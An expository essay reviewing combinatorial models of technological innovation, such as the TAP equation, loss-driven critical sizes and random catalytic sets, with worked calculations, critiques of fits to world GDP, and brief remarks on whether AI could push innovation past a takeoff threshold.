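# Combinatorial models of technological innovation and whether AI progress shows critical-mass transitions

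## How tools combine, and what a sudden transition would mean

Combinatorial models of innovation describe mathematically how technology grows. They start from the observation that people make new technologies by combining or modifying existing ones, which economists call combinatorial innovation or recombination. The toolbase, written M or N in the equations, is the stock of distinct technologies available for combining at a given time. If a larger toolbase allows more combinations, and more combinations bring more inventions, then each invention helps produce others, and technology could grow slowly for millennia before accelerating sharply. Researchers disagree about whether this acceleration is inevitable, whether it happens only above some critical stock of tools, or whether the effort of finding good combinations keeps growth steady. The same question arises for artificial intelligence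 (AI), because new AI methods also build on old ones and AI may itself take over part of the inventing.

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) treats the airplane as a combination of two existing goods, the glider and the internal combustion engine. Neither was new when the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But this description greatly simplifies the invention, because a working airplane also needs a propeller, some means of steering, and an engine that delivers a lot of power for its weight, which ruled out steam.

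In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*, the economist W. Brian Arthur claims that every technology has parents, the earlier technologies it was built from. This holds even for penicillin. Fleming started from a natural effect of a mould, but turning that effect into a treatment took existing methods for isolating, purifying and delivering the active substance. Arthur admits that which of those methods count as penicillin's parents is partly a matter of taste. That does not undermine his claim, but it is more of a problem for a model that counts parents, because the count depends on which methods the modeller includes.

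### Early versions of the idea

In *The Theory of Economic Development*, the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter described production as combining available materials and forces, and producing something new as combining them differently. According to *Schumpeter's New Combinations* (Kurz, 2012), the German original came out in 1911. Economic development, for Schumpeter, consisted of the new combinations that arrive in a leap. Adding more mail coaches, for example, never produces a railway. His combinations went beyond technology to include opening a new market or reorganising an industry. He remarked that each round of development prepares the ground for the next, but set this aside to keep his exposition simple.

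In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that the more material culture a society already has, or "the more there is to invent with", the more inventions its people will produce. Nobody could have built a street car out of what existed in the last ice age. In *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution*, Arthur (2016) presents this passage as a hint towards his own theory. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) places Ogburn and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan among the first academics to study technological innovation systematically.

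Ogburn compared the growth of culture to compound interest but saw several problems with the comparison. Societies lose some of their techniques. Some inventions lead to far more successors than others do (steam power led to more than the turbine), so growth should come in jumps. Hostility to novelty can also hold back invention, however many techniques a society already has. He cited the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who thought that culture grows very slowly until it passes a threshold and then grows rapidly. Ogburn didn't put any of this into an equation, but much of the later debate is about these points.

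Arthur explained how new technologies are built from existing ones and gave many examples. For example, engineers in 1911 and 1912 combined the triode, a vacuum tube with a third electrode, with ordinary circuit parts to make an amplifier. Slightly different combinations produced the oscillator, the radio transmitter and the logic circuits of early computers. Each product became a possible component of the next, so the order of discovery shaped what came later.

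The adjacent possible, a term from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, is the set of things that people can make in one step from what already exists. Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, traces the theory to a work of 2000 in which Kauffman was explaining the diversity of living things. ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025) illustrates the idea with the hafted axe, which was in the adjacent possible once people had stones, sticks and cord, and the train, which had to wait for the steam locomotive. Builders then coupled the locomotive to carriages designed for horses. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, use the term more loosely and put the Space Shuttle in the adjacent possible of the early twentieth century, when Robert Goddard was still trying to invent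 rocketry. The Shuttle was then many steps away, so it does not fit the one-step definition, which lends itself better to counting.

### Counting combinations

Ten tools make 45 pairs, because each of the 10 can go with 9 others and halving the resulting 90 removes the double counting. In general, N tools make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of tools from 10 to 20 more than quadruples the number of pairs, from 45 to 190. The number of triples grows faster, and the number of all subsets grows fastest, as 2 to the power N, because each tool is either in a given subset or out of it.

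| Tools | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | about 1.1 trillion |

(The last column includes the empty set and the single tools, which makes little difference.) Adding one tool to N existing tools creates N new pairs but doubles the number of subsets. A modeller who lets any number of tools combine therefore assumes much faster growth than one who allows only pairs. Koppl and colleagues use the TAP equation (for "theory of the adjacent possible"), which adds to the stock of goods a small fraction of all combinations of existing goods. In practice, they limit combinations to four goods.

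The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* calculates how a stock of ideas grows when ideas combine only in pairs. A stock of 100 ideas makes 4,950 pairs. If researchers test them all and 1% prove viable, they gain 49 ideas, rounding down. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these yield another 61. Over the next three rounds, the stock grows from 210 to 319, 607 and 1,939. The percentage gain falls from 49% in the first round to 41% in the second before it climbs, so a process heading for explosive growth can look for a while as if it were slowing down.

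### Possible, useful, tested and adopted

These counts are of possible combinations, most of which a society never sees. In an experiment with Wolfgang Polak, Arthur had a computer program combine simple logic circuits at random, keep those that met a listed need, and reuse them as parts. Within 250,000 steps, it produced an eight-bit adder, a circuit with 16 inputs and 9 outputs. Sixteen inputs have 65,536 possible settings, and each output can be on or off for each setting. That allows about 10^177,554 different circuits, far too many to try one by one. The program succeeded because simpler circuits also met listed needs, so it kept them and used them to build more complex ones.

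Far fewer combinations are useful than are possible. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives the example of chicken ice cream, which is possible but not useful. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useful combinations are "only a small minority" of those a mathematician could make, and that invention consists of choosing them (quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré*).

Then somebody has to test a combination, which takes labour and time. Schumpeter insisted that the best method of production in an economy is the best that people have tried and become familiar with, and that better ones may exist that nobody has tried. He also insisted that inventions are economically irrelevant until someone carries them into practice, which he thought calls for quite different aptitudes from inventing. Koppl and colleagues retell a story from Petronius about an artisan who showed Caesar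 a cup of malleable, unbreakable glass. The emperor had him killed so that the secret would not make gold worthless. If the story were true, the glass would have been possible, useful and tested, but not adopted. Adoption by users also differs from adoption as an ingredient in other technologies. Arthur (2009) observes in *Does Technology Evolve?* that most new technologies serve only their own purpose and never become building blocks for others.

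Models have to reduce all this to a few parameters. Koppl and colleagues count only goods that raise value, and they assign a fixed probability of success to combinations of each size. Diamond objects that fixed parameters leave out the inventor, because the odds of success surely vary with funding, property rights and persistence. Koppl and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They argue that a varying probability would complicate the story, but that even a very low probability eventually leads to takeoff.

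That answer covers a success rate that fluctuates, but not one that keeps falling as the toolbase grows. The rate might fall if the capacity to test combinations grows only in proportion to the number of tools, N. Pairs grow roughly as N², so the share of pairs that anyone tests shrinks as 1/N, and the number of new tools per year is proportional to N. The toolbase then grows at a constant percentage rate, even though the number of possible combinations grows much faster. The economists Martin Weitzman and Charles Jones built models of growth around limits on what a society can extract from its possible combinations.

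### What each pattern would look like in data

A stock of tools that grows at a constant percentage rate grows exponentially. If dM/dt = gM, the stock after t years is M₀e^(gt), where M₀ is the stock at the start. At 1% a year, 100 tools become about 272 after a century, and the stock doubles about every 69 years. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale it looks flat for a long time and then steep, so people often mistake it for a takeoff. Extending the chart by a century moves the apparent elbow, so a "hockey stick" on an ordinary scale is weak evidence of any transition.

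Hyperbolic growth is faster than that. The percentage growth rate itself rises in proportion to the stock, so dM/dt = cM². The solution is M(t) = M₀/(1 − cM₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(cM₀). If we start again with 100 tools, initially growing at 1% a year, then c = 0.0001. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25 and the next 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. The point at which M becomes infinite is called a finite-time singularity, or blow-up. No toolbase can be infinite, so the equation must fail before that date. Any power of M above 1 leads to a singularity, though a power only slightly above 1 can put the date very far off.

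Hyperbolic growth would show in data as doubling times that keep shortening. In the squared case, a plot of 1/M would fall along a straight line towards zero. Steel and colleagues stress that a process can tend to infinity without ever exploding at a finite date, as exponential growth does. A period of hyperbolic growth can also turn out to be the lower half of an S-curve. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues estimated that world population was heading for a singularity, which they dated, with some irony, to Friday, 13 November 2026. Koppl and colleagues point out that growth rates began to fall within about a decade, well before reaching the levels the curve required.

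A toolbase is at a critical size when inventions just replace losses. Suppose a society with M tools invents 0.0001 × M² tools a year and forgets 2% of its stock. Gains and losses balance at M = 200. With 150 tools, it gains 2.25 a year and loses 3, so the stock shrinks. With 250, it gains 6.25 and loses 5, so the stock grows, and by more each year. Chance makes the threshold less sharp when numbers are small. Thresholds also occur in models of random catalytic networks, where existing tools help to produce new ones, but they arise through a different mechanism.

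Evidence for a critical size would come from comparing several societies or fields and finding that small stocks of tools dwindled while large ones took off. A single series from a society whose stock took off can hardly settle whether a threshold exists, because a hyperbolic curve with no threshold is also flat at first and steep later. Records from societies whose stocks shrank would help, but those societies probably left the fewest.

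A phase boundary lies in a model's parameters, such as the success rate of a combination, where a critical size is a level of the stock itself. The term comes from physics, where a line on a chart of temperature and pressure separates ice from liquid water. The example of the 100 ideas contains one. At a success rate of 1% the stock explodes. At 0.4%, with researchers still testing each pair only once, they run out of fresh pairs faster than new ideas supply them, and the stock levels off at about 138. The boundary for 100 starting ideas lies just above 0.5%, and for 200 it lies near 0.25%. (If researchers may retry failed pairs with the same odds each round, the stall disappears, so a great deal hangs on a modest-looking assumption.)

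A series that stays on one side of a phase boundary does not show that the boundary exists. If the system crossed it, the kind of growth would change soon after something altered the parameter. For instance, doubling times that had been lengthening would start to shorten. An observer could easily confuse such a crossing with a stock growing past its critical size while the parameters stayed constant.

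A trend break is a lasting change in a growth rate, say from 2% a year to 4%, which cuts the doubling time from about 35 years to about 17. On a logarithmic scale it appears as two straight lines that meet at a kink. It need not involve a threshold, and the series does not diverge at a finite date as a hyperbola does. When the data are sparse and noisy, two straight lines also fit a gently curving hyperbolic series fairly well, and several breaks in a row can look like a hyperbola. The way to tell them apart is to check whether the growth rate keeps rising within each segment, as it would in a hyperbolic series. A change in how the quantity is counted can also produce a kink, and a one-time jump in the level, after which growth returns to its old rate, can look like a break until enough later data arrive.

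### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how the yearly number of inventions depends on the stock, M. If it rises more than in proportion to M and nothing offsets it, the equation predicts that M becomes infinite in finite time. Losses can offset it when the stock is small, which creates a threshold that M must pass before growth takes off. The effort of searching for useful combinations can offset it at every size, and then growth may stay exponential or slow down, however many combinations are possible.

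AI could change the balance by reducing the resources each test requires or by picking better candidates to test. In the simple model where testing capacity keeps pace with the toolbase, multiplying that capacity by a fixed factor would produce faster exponential growth, which is a trend break. An explosion would require testing capacity to grow faster than the toolbase. This could happen, for example, if each improvement in AI increased the capacity to find the next one by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the search.

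## The view that takeoff is inevitable

Before the Industrial Revolution, average world income per head stayed between about 450 and 700 dollars a year, in 1990 prices. It reached about 870 by 1870 and more than 7,600 by 2008. Scholars have traced this takeoff to Calvinism, to the institutions that followed England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, to a new respect for merchants and to many other things, without reaching a consensus. Koppl and colleagues argue that it needed no special cause. In their account, people have tinkered with whatever was at hand since the first composite tools, about 300,000 years ago. The same tinkering produced first a long plateau and then an explosion, which began in England largely by accident.

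This account is appealing because it uses one process, always at work, to explain two eras that seem to need different explanations. An obvious objection is that technology improved a good deal before 1800 while ordinary incomes barely moved. Koppl and colleagues give a Malthusian answer. As long as goods multiplied slowly, population grew and used up the gains, and incomes rose only once goods multiplied faster than people could. They admit that their model does not explain why birth rates later fell.

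Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues made the same case at book length in *Explaining Technology* (2023). They called the explosion inevitable once the process had begun, at least two thousand years ago.

### The TAP equation

The argument rests on one equation:

M(t+1) − M(t) = P × [α₁C(M,1) + α₂C(M,2) + α₃C(M,3) + … ]

M is the number of distinct types of goods at time t, so the left side is the increase in that number over one time step. C(M,i) is the number of ways to pick i goods from M, and Pα_i is the probability that a set of i goods yields a new good. P raises or lowers this probability for sets of every size, while the weights α_i let it fall as sets get larger. The first term covers changes to a single good, such as a better axe, and the later terms cover combinations of two or more goods. The equation doesn't subtract goods because Koppl and colleagues use it to represent the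 net increase.

They reason that making a new good uses labour and materials, so people will keep making it only if it is worth more than whatever it displaces. Every addition to M therefore raises output.

For their calculations, they set α_i to 1/(6i)² for up to four goods and to zero for more than four. With 50 goods, the terms look like this:

| Goods in the set | Number of sets | Weight | Sets × weight |
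|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1/36 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 1/144 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 1/324 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 1/576 | 399.8 |

Any given set of four is the least likely to produce a new good, but there are so many of them that they supply 85% of the new goods. The largest sets the model allows will always supply most of the new goods once the number of existing goods, M, is big enough. With a cap of four, the yearly additions grow roughly as M⁴, so doubling M multiplies them by about sixteen.

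### Why the stock reaches infinity

Steel and colleagues turned the TAP equation into a random process in continuous time and proved that, without losses, the stock explodes with probability one. When there are n items, new ones arrive at a total rate λₙ, the sum in the TAP equation with n in place of M. The wait for the next item is random and averages 1/λₙ. The time to explosion, T, is the sum of all the waits from the starting stock M₀ onwards, so its average is the infinite sum 1/λ(M₀) + 1/λ(M₀+1) + 1/λ(M₀+2) + …

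Infinitely many waits can add up to a finite time if they shrink fast enough. Suppose that only pairs combine, each at a rate a. Then λₙ = a·n(n − 1)/2, and the average wait is 2/(a·n(n − 1)), which equals (2/a) × [1/(n − 1) − 1/n]. In the sum of these waits, each −1/n cancels the +1/n in the next term, leaving 2/(a(M₀ − 1)). Starting with ten items and a = 0.01, this is about 22 time units. Allowing larger combinations shortens the waits. But if people can modify single items and not combine them, the waits are 1/(an), and the sum 1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + … grows without limit. The stock then grows exponentially but doesn't become infinite in a finite time. The proof therefore rests almost entirely on the assumption that pairs, or larger sets, keep yielding new items at a fixed rate however many there are.

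In the worked example, the rate for a set of i items is P × αⁱ, which gives λₙ = P × [(1 + α)ⁿ − 1] by the binomial theorem. The example starts with 10 items and sets α = 0.01 and P = 1. The first wait averages 9.6 time units. The average wait falls to 0.59 with 100 items and 0.007 with 500. The average waits in the infinite series add up to 241.73 units. Of that total, going from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 units, going from 100 to 500 takes about 46, and going from 500 to infinity takes 0.7.

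Steel and colleagues give the standard deviation of the explosion time as 12.26, but this seems to be an error. A random wait of this kind has a standard deviation equal to its mean, and the variances of independent waits add up. The first two waits, with means of 9.56 and 8.65, already have a combined standard deviation of 12.9, and the formula in the paper's theorem gives about 27.8 for the whole series. The expanded version of the formula multiplies successive terms by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and omitting those multipliers gives exactly 12.26. Ten simulated runs had a spread of only 11.17, which is hard to reconcile with 27.8, and the error does not explain this difference.

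The larger figure strengthens the claim that England's lead was an accident, because two societies that start with the same ten items would typically explode about 30 time units apart by chance alone. The early waits, up to the 21st item, account for nearly two-thirds of the variance.

### Infinity and discrete steps

The original TAP equation moves in discrete steps, and in that form M never becomes infinite. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023) work through the extreme case in which every combination of two or more items succeeds. The stock grows from 2 items to 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸, and the next value is 2 raised to that power. Each value is finite because a finite stock has finitely many subsets, so each step can add only finitely many items.

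In continuous time, the same process does diverge. If sets of every size have the same odds of producing a new item, each new item at least doubles the number of combinations, and so the rate of invention. Each wait is then at most half as long as the one before, so infinitely many items arrive within twice the first wait. The stepwise version avoids this only because its steps have a fixed length. When the stock would otherwise double several times within a step, the equation delays the extra growth until the next step.

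In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) conclude that researchers should be wary of singularities, since real systems are discrete and finite and the discrete equation can be run past the supposed date. But an economy can't hold 10³⁸ types of goods any more than it can hold infinitely many, so as models of technology, the discrete and continuous equations must both fail at around the same time.

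### Exponential growth with almost no warning

Modifying one thing is often much easier than combining several. Dogs, as Cortês and colleagues put it, evolve through mutation and through breeding with other dogs, and do not merge their genomes with that of a coffee bean they happened to chew. Their two-scale version of the equation therefore gives modification a rate α₁ and all larger combinations a much smaller rate α:

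M(t+1) = M(t) + α₁M(t) + α × (number of sets of two or more items)

They set α₁ = 0.01 and α = 0.000001, with no losses. At first modification does nearly all the work, and the stock grows by 1% a step. The number of sets is close to 2 to the power M, however, so it doubles with each new item. Combination catches up with modification when α × 2^M is about equal to α₁M, which happens near 17 items. Cortês and colleagues put the explosion at around step 210. (That is about how long a stock of 2 takes to reach 17 at 1% a step.)

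The growth rate is 1.01% a step at 10 items, 1.12% at 14 and 1.77% at 17. Eleven steps later, the stock exceeds any practical limit. An observer who measured growth to the nearest tenth of a percent would see a steady 1.0% for about 180 steps, then have about 35 more steps to notice the change. Cortês and colleagues conclude that nobody could predict when such an explosion would happen until it had begun.

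The warning is this short because the model lets sets of every size combine. With the rates above, combination goes from adding a hundredth as much as modification to adding the same amount in about 50 steps. This would take about 130 steps if people could combine at most four items, and nearly 400 if they could combine only pairs. For most of its length, the curve would look the same if α were zero, so a long run of exponential growth does not rule out a coming explosion, but the two-scale equation does not make one more likely either.

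### The fit to world GDP

Koppl and colleagues tested their model on world gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, from AD 1 to 2015. They used a standard formula for output:

Y = M × K^β × L^(1−β)

Y is world GDP, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings and so on), L is population and β is 1/3. Each year, people save a quarter of output and add it to the capital stock, and 6% of the stock wears out. The model has nine parameters, including the starting values of GDP, goods and population. The fit starts with either 50 or 88 goods. Nobody has counted M over this period, so the researchers chose its starting value, P and the weights to make the simulated GDP follow the real one.

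Koppl and colleagues took population from historical estimates instead of explaining it with their model. In their formula, doubling the population doubles output once capital has caught up. World population rose from 170 million at the start of the series to about 7.3 billion in 2015, a factor of about 43, while income per head rose by a factor of 11 to 17. On a logarithmic scale, population growth therefore accounts for more than half of the rise in world GDP, and the population series already has the shape of a hockey stick.

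M accounts for the rise in income per head. Higher output also leads to more saving and more capital, so income per head is proportional to M^1.5. An 11- to 17-fold rise in income per head therefore requires M to grow only five- to sevenfold, say from 50 goods to 300. Steel and colleagues guess that Cro-Magnon people already had several hundred kinds of stone tools and that there are billions of kinds of tools now. The M in the fit is therefore an index of productivity, even though it is called a number of goods.

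The published numbers also put the takeoff too early if each step is a year, as the depreciation rate suggests. For 50 goods, the last column of the table above adds up to 470, and multiplying by the published P of about 0.0006 gives 0.28 new goods in the first step. The stock then explodes before AD 100, and P would have to be about thirty times smaller to delay this until modern times. Diamond quotes the same values from the 2023 book, so a simple misprint seems unlikely. The simulations may have used a different time step.

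Koppl and colleagues say they have taken on the easier task of explaining the past and leave prediction to others. But an equation in which growth keeps accelerating also has implications for the present. If additions to M are proportional to M⁴, M becomes infinite after 1/(3g) years, where g is its current annual growth rate. Income per head grew by about 1.6% a year between 1870 and 2008, which corresponds to about 1% for M. Starting from that rate, M would become infinite in about 32 years, and its growth rate would double within the first 16. Diamond cites several economists, including Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon, who think innovation has been slowing down.

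An independent measure of technology would make a better test. In *A reconstruction of the time series of global technology*, Paradiso updates a record of inventions that Samuel Lilley published in 1948 and finds that the level of technology over seven thousand years moved much like world income per head. This supports the link between technology and income, which nearly every theory of the Industrial Revolution accepts, but it doesn't show whether technology grew through the kind of combinations that the TAP equation counts.

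### Rival explanations of the same curve

Any theory of the Industrial Revolution has to produce a long plateau and a steep rise, so producing them is not much evidence for one theory over another. Matching the date of the rise is no evidence for this model, because the average time to explosion in the theorem of Steel and colleagues is proportional to 1/P, and one can match any date by choosing P.

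Steel and colleagues mention a rival explanation, in which inventions don't lead to further inventions and the rate of invention rose over one or two centuries because of changes such as mass production and faster transport. They reply that those changes also came from combining earlier ideas. That may well be true, but we can't tell from the GDP curve.

Bellina and colleagues fit world GDP without counting goods. They assume that GDP grows in proportion to GDP times population, and they observe that population has risen roughly as the square root of GDP. Growth is then proportional to GDP^1.5, which produces a hyperbola. They present this as a combinatorial model too, but it multiplies people by output and does not require combining one tool with another.

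Unified growth theory is a more serious competitor. Economists in this tradition, such as Oded Galor and David Weil, build models in which an economy moves by itself from Malthusian stagnation to modern growth. Technology improves with education, research or the number of people who have ideas, and parents choose how many children to have and how much to invest in each. Koppl and colleagues object that these models treat technology as a single number, leave out how people invent things, and presuppose fairly modern markets and deliberate research, neither of which existed for most of the plateau. These objections have some force. They also complain that the only such model they know to produce a hockey stick in population, GDP and income needs a lot of parameters. This complaint is weaker, because their own model has nine parameters and takes population as given. Unified growth theorists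 try to derive the population curve and the later fall in birth rates, which Koppl and colleagues leave unexplained.

Diamond (2026) calls the exercise curve-fitting. He argues that the low P and the cap of four goods were chosen because they give the right shape, and were never shown to be realistic. He points out that even a pencil has five basic components. This example is less damaging than he thinks, because a good made from four others inherits all of their parts, and the cap limits only how many goods people can combine in a single step. His point about output is stronger. The assembly line made Ford's factories far more productive by turning out huge numbers of identical cars, but in the model technology can raise output only by increasing the variety of goods.

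He also asks why the takeoff happened where it did. In the year 1000, China had more technologies than England and many more people, so the Chinese had more combinations to try. North and South Korea had the same history and tools in 1945, but have become vastly different since.

Luck is a poor explanation for China's case, because it matters a great deal when a society has ten items but much less later. In the worked example of Steel and colleagues, a society with 100 items is on average 47 time units from its explosion, and one with 120 items is about 36 away. The standard deviations are by then only around 3 or 4, so the society with 120 items would explode first well over nine times in ten. If China had the larger stock and still came second, either its P was lower or the two countries did not have separate stocks.

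Koppl and colleagues reply that what they call grabbing, such as officials in medieval China seizing property in the emperor's name, lowers P and so only delays takeoff. According to Diamond, the 2023 book also concedes that rival theories may explain the timing and place of takeoff to some degree. This is a large concession because the wait is proportional to 1/P, so institutions that cut P to a tenth turn a wait of 2,000 years into one of 20,000. People who ask why the Industrial Revolution happened mostly want to know why it came when it did, and that depends almost entirely on the size of P.

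The reply also requires P to stay high enough for long enough. If P changes over time, the explosion comes when the running total of P reaches a certain amount, which averages 241.73 in the worked example. A society whose P starts at 1 and halves every 100 time units accumulates only 144, even if it lasts forever, so it would almost certainly never take off. Takeoff is certain only if the running total grows without limit. It does if P is low but steady or keeps recovering, but it may not if P declines permanently.

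Limited resources can also hinder takeoff. Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, objects that the original equation assumes unlimited resources. In his version, the number of items is capped, items wear out, and making new ones uses up a resource that regrows. When the resource regrows at a rate of 0.2, the number of items still takes off, but only up to the cap. At 0.1 it goes through endless booms and busts, because each burst of invention exhausts the resource, and at 0.075 it rises briefly and then collapses.

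## The view that takeoff needs a critical stock of tools

The proof that takeoff is certain assumes that people never lose a technology. If they can lose one, a small stock may shrink faster than invention rebuilds it. The simplest model with this property lets pairs of tools combine and removes a fixed fraction of the stock each year:

dM/dt = bM² − mM

Here b sets how often pairs yield new tools, and m is the yearly rate of loss. Gains equal losses at the critical size, M = m/b. Doubling the loss rate doubles the critical size, and doubling b halves it.

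The society in the earlier example had b = 0.0001 and m = 0.02, so its critical size was 200 tools. (These numbers are only an illustration, and no data set lies behind them.) The equation has an exact solution. A stock M₀ that starts above the critical size M_c becomes infinite after this many years:

T = (1/m) × ln[M₀/(M₀ − M_c)]

A society that starts with 220 tools takes 50 × ln 11, or about 120 years, to take off. One that starts with 400 takes about 35. Without losses, they would need only 45 and 25 years, so losses delay takeoff much more when a society starts just above the critical size than when it starts well above it. A society that starts with 180 tools has 110 left after one century and 28 after two.

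At first, the society with 180 tools would be hard to tell from the one with 220, because the first loses a tool only about every three years and the second gains one only slightly more often. Solé and De Domenico (2025), in *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life*, compare this kind of balance to a marble on top of a hill, which rolls away at the slightest push. A society is therefore unlikely to stay near the critical stock of tools for long, and historians are unlikely to find one there.

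### Losses in the TAP equation

Steel and colleagues added losses to their random version of the TAP equation by giving each item the same chance, μ, of disappearing per unit of time. They proved that the process then ends in either explosion or extinction, and that the average time until it does is finite. Both endings are possible from any starting stock. Extinction is less likely with a larger stock and almost certain if μ is high enough.

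They also ran ten simulations with 10 starting items, μ = 0.01 and the same success rates as in their earlier example (α = 0.01 and P = 1). Seven runs exploded and three died out. Explosion followed quickly once a run had about 100 items, and they remark that either outcome was possible until then. But extinction becomes unlikely well before that point. Under the standard formula for processes of this kind, the chance of extinction is about 49% with 10 items, 17% with 20, 4% with 30 and less than 0.1% with 50.

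These runs have no critical size of the kind in the simple model. Each item produces a modified version of itself at a rate of 0.01, which exactly replaces the losses, so every successful combination is a net gain however small the stock is. The three runs that died out did so by chance. If we double μ to 0.02, losses exceed gains until the stock reaches about 127 items, and a stock of 10 is almost certain to disappear. The critical size in this model therefore depends heavily on whether modification alone can replace losses.

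Cortês and colleagues left out modification and calculated the critical loss rate for a given starting stock. If every set of two or more items succeeds at the same rate α, it is:

μ_critical = α × (2^M₀ − M₀ − 1)/M₀

This is the number of items gained in the first step divided by the number of items at the start. With two items and α = 0.01, it comes to 0.005. They then tried loss rates closer and closer to this value:

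| Loss rate per step | Steps to blow-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 94 |
| 0.004 | 167 |
| 0.0049 | 327 |
| 0.00499 | 504 |
| 0.004999 | 686 |
| 0.01 | never |

Even at 99.98% of the critical rate, the blow-up takes only eight times as long as it would without losses. Each tenfold reduction in the gap to the critical rate adds about 180 steps to the wait, because the stock's small lead over the balancing point grows by about 1.3% a step and so takes about 180 steps to grow tenfold.

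Cortês and colleagues conclude that the loss rate is not a very crucial parameter, because it either wipes out the stock or soon stops mattering. That is reasonable for predicting when a growing stock will explode, but misleading for predicting whether a small society will ever take off, because near the balancing point a slight change in the loss rate decides the outcome.

Their conclusion also depends heavily on letting items combine in sets of every size. If the loss rate rises tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05, the critical size in their model rises only from 2 items to about 5, because each extra item doubles the number of sets. In the model with pairs, it would rise tenfold. With ten items and α = 0.01, the formula gives a critical loss rate above 1, so no loss rate could prevent the explosion. A society would need a large critical stock only if people can combine just a few things at a time.

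### A threshold without any losses

A threshold can also arise without losses. *The phase transition in random catalytic sets*, by Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner, describes a model in which nothing disappears, yet a small stock still fails to take off. The term "catalytic" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst helps other substances react.

Imagine a list of all the goods that could ever exist. A production rule states that a certain pair of goods makes a certain third one. A hammer and a block of iron, for instance, make sheet metal, but no rule turns gold and helium into anything. Since nobody knows the full set of rules, the model scatters them at random, so that an average of r different pairs can make each good. This average is the rule density. (The original paper uses r for twice this number, but the later papers count as here.)

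A society starts with a random fraction a₀ of all possible goods. It makes everything that its pairs allow, then everything that the new pairs allow, and so on until it runs out. Thurner and Hanel (2008), in *Physics of evolution*, write the growth of the fraction a as:

a(t+1) = a(t) + r × [1 − a(t)] × [a(t)² − a(t−1)²]

A society that has a fraction a of all goods has both goods in a fraction a² of all pairs. Subtracting the previous round's a² leaves the pairs that have just become available, since the society has already used the others. The factor 1 − a(t) is there because some of these pairs make goods the society already has. In the first round every available pair is new, so a(−1) is zero.

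When r = 5, a society that starts with 5% of all possible goods gains 1.2 percentage points in the first round and 0.6 in the second, and stops at about 8%. If it starts with 6%, its gain per round falls from 1.7 points to about 0.5 by the eighth round, but then starts to rise. The society has 14% of all goods after ten rounds, 40% after eighteen and 63% after nineteen. In the next round the equation overshoots 100%, because it counts a good twice if two pairs produce it at once. With that corrected, the society ends up with about 99%.

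This jump can occur only if r is above about 2. Each good is an ingredient in 2r rules on average. When a new good arrives, the other ingredient in a given rule already exists with probability a, and the good that the rule makes is still missing with probability 1 − a. So each new good leads to about 2r × a × (1 − a) further new goods. The chain of inventions grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Since a(1 − a) is at most 1/4, the number can exceed 1 only if r is above 2.

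Solé and De Domenico describe a similar transition in random networks, where scattered clusters merge into one giant cluster once nodes have more than one link on average.

The model therefore has a phase boundary at a rule density of about 2, and a critical size that exists only above that density. The critical size falls as r rises, from about 18% of all possible goods when r is just above 2 to 10% when r is 3 and 5.5% when r is 5. Hanel and colleagues compare the jump to a change between a liquid and a gas, and the equation for the final diversity has the same form as a standard equation for real gases.

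### What the threshold depends on

When the number of possible goods is huge, a society that starts with few of them can need a rule density far above 2 to take off. If it starts with 100 goods out of a billion possible ones, a₀ is one in ten million, and r would have to be about 2.5 million. Few people would guess that a typical good can be made in millions of ways, but a billion goods form so many pairs that only about one pair in 200 would have to make anything.

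For small starting stocks, takeoff occurs when the number of goods times the success rate of a pair exceeds one half. With 100 goods, the success rate has to be above 0.5%. This is the same threshold as in the earlier example of 100 ideas, because the two models are essentially the same until the supply of possible goods starts to run out.

The TAP equation has no such threshold because it allows failed combinations to succeed later, which the random catalytic model rules out. The truth is probably in between, since some combinations can never work, while others fail because the inventor lacked skill or money and could succeed later. But many combinations fail because they lack a third component. If adding it brings success, the result is a new combination of three, which the random catalytic model can handle if it allows larger sets.

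*Studies in the physics of evolution* (Hanel, Klimek and Thurner, 2007) allows for rules with any fixed number of ingredients, and finds that a society needs a larger starting stock if each product takes three. With r = 5, the same reasoning as before puts the critical size at about 20% of all possible goods for three ingredients, compared with 5.5% for two. In the TAP equation, by contrast, larger combinations speed up the explosion. The models disagree because the TAP equation adds the larger sets to the smaller ones, while the 2007 model keeps the number of rules the same and makes each harder to satisfy. People can't build an engine with dozens of parts until all the parts exist, but the engine may be one of a vast number of things they could build from dozens of parts.

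Even knowing the rule density would not be enough to fully predict how a society develops. Thurner and Hanel ran a version of the model that also has suppressive pairs, which eliminate a good. In two runs with the same parameters but different random rules, diversity alternated between high and low in one and stayed low in the other.

### Collapse

A society that has passed the threshold may still fall back. Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner, in *Towards a physics of evolution*, start with nearly all possible goods and remove some at random. Any other good disappears once it has lost every pair of goods that can make it, and its loss may break the pairs behind other goods. Beyond a critical number of removals, this cascade destroys almost everything. Hanel, Klimek and Thurner find that the total losses give almost no warning before the breakdown, and that the breakdown takes fewer removals when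 products need three ingredients instead of two.

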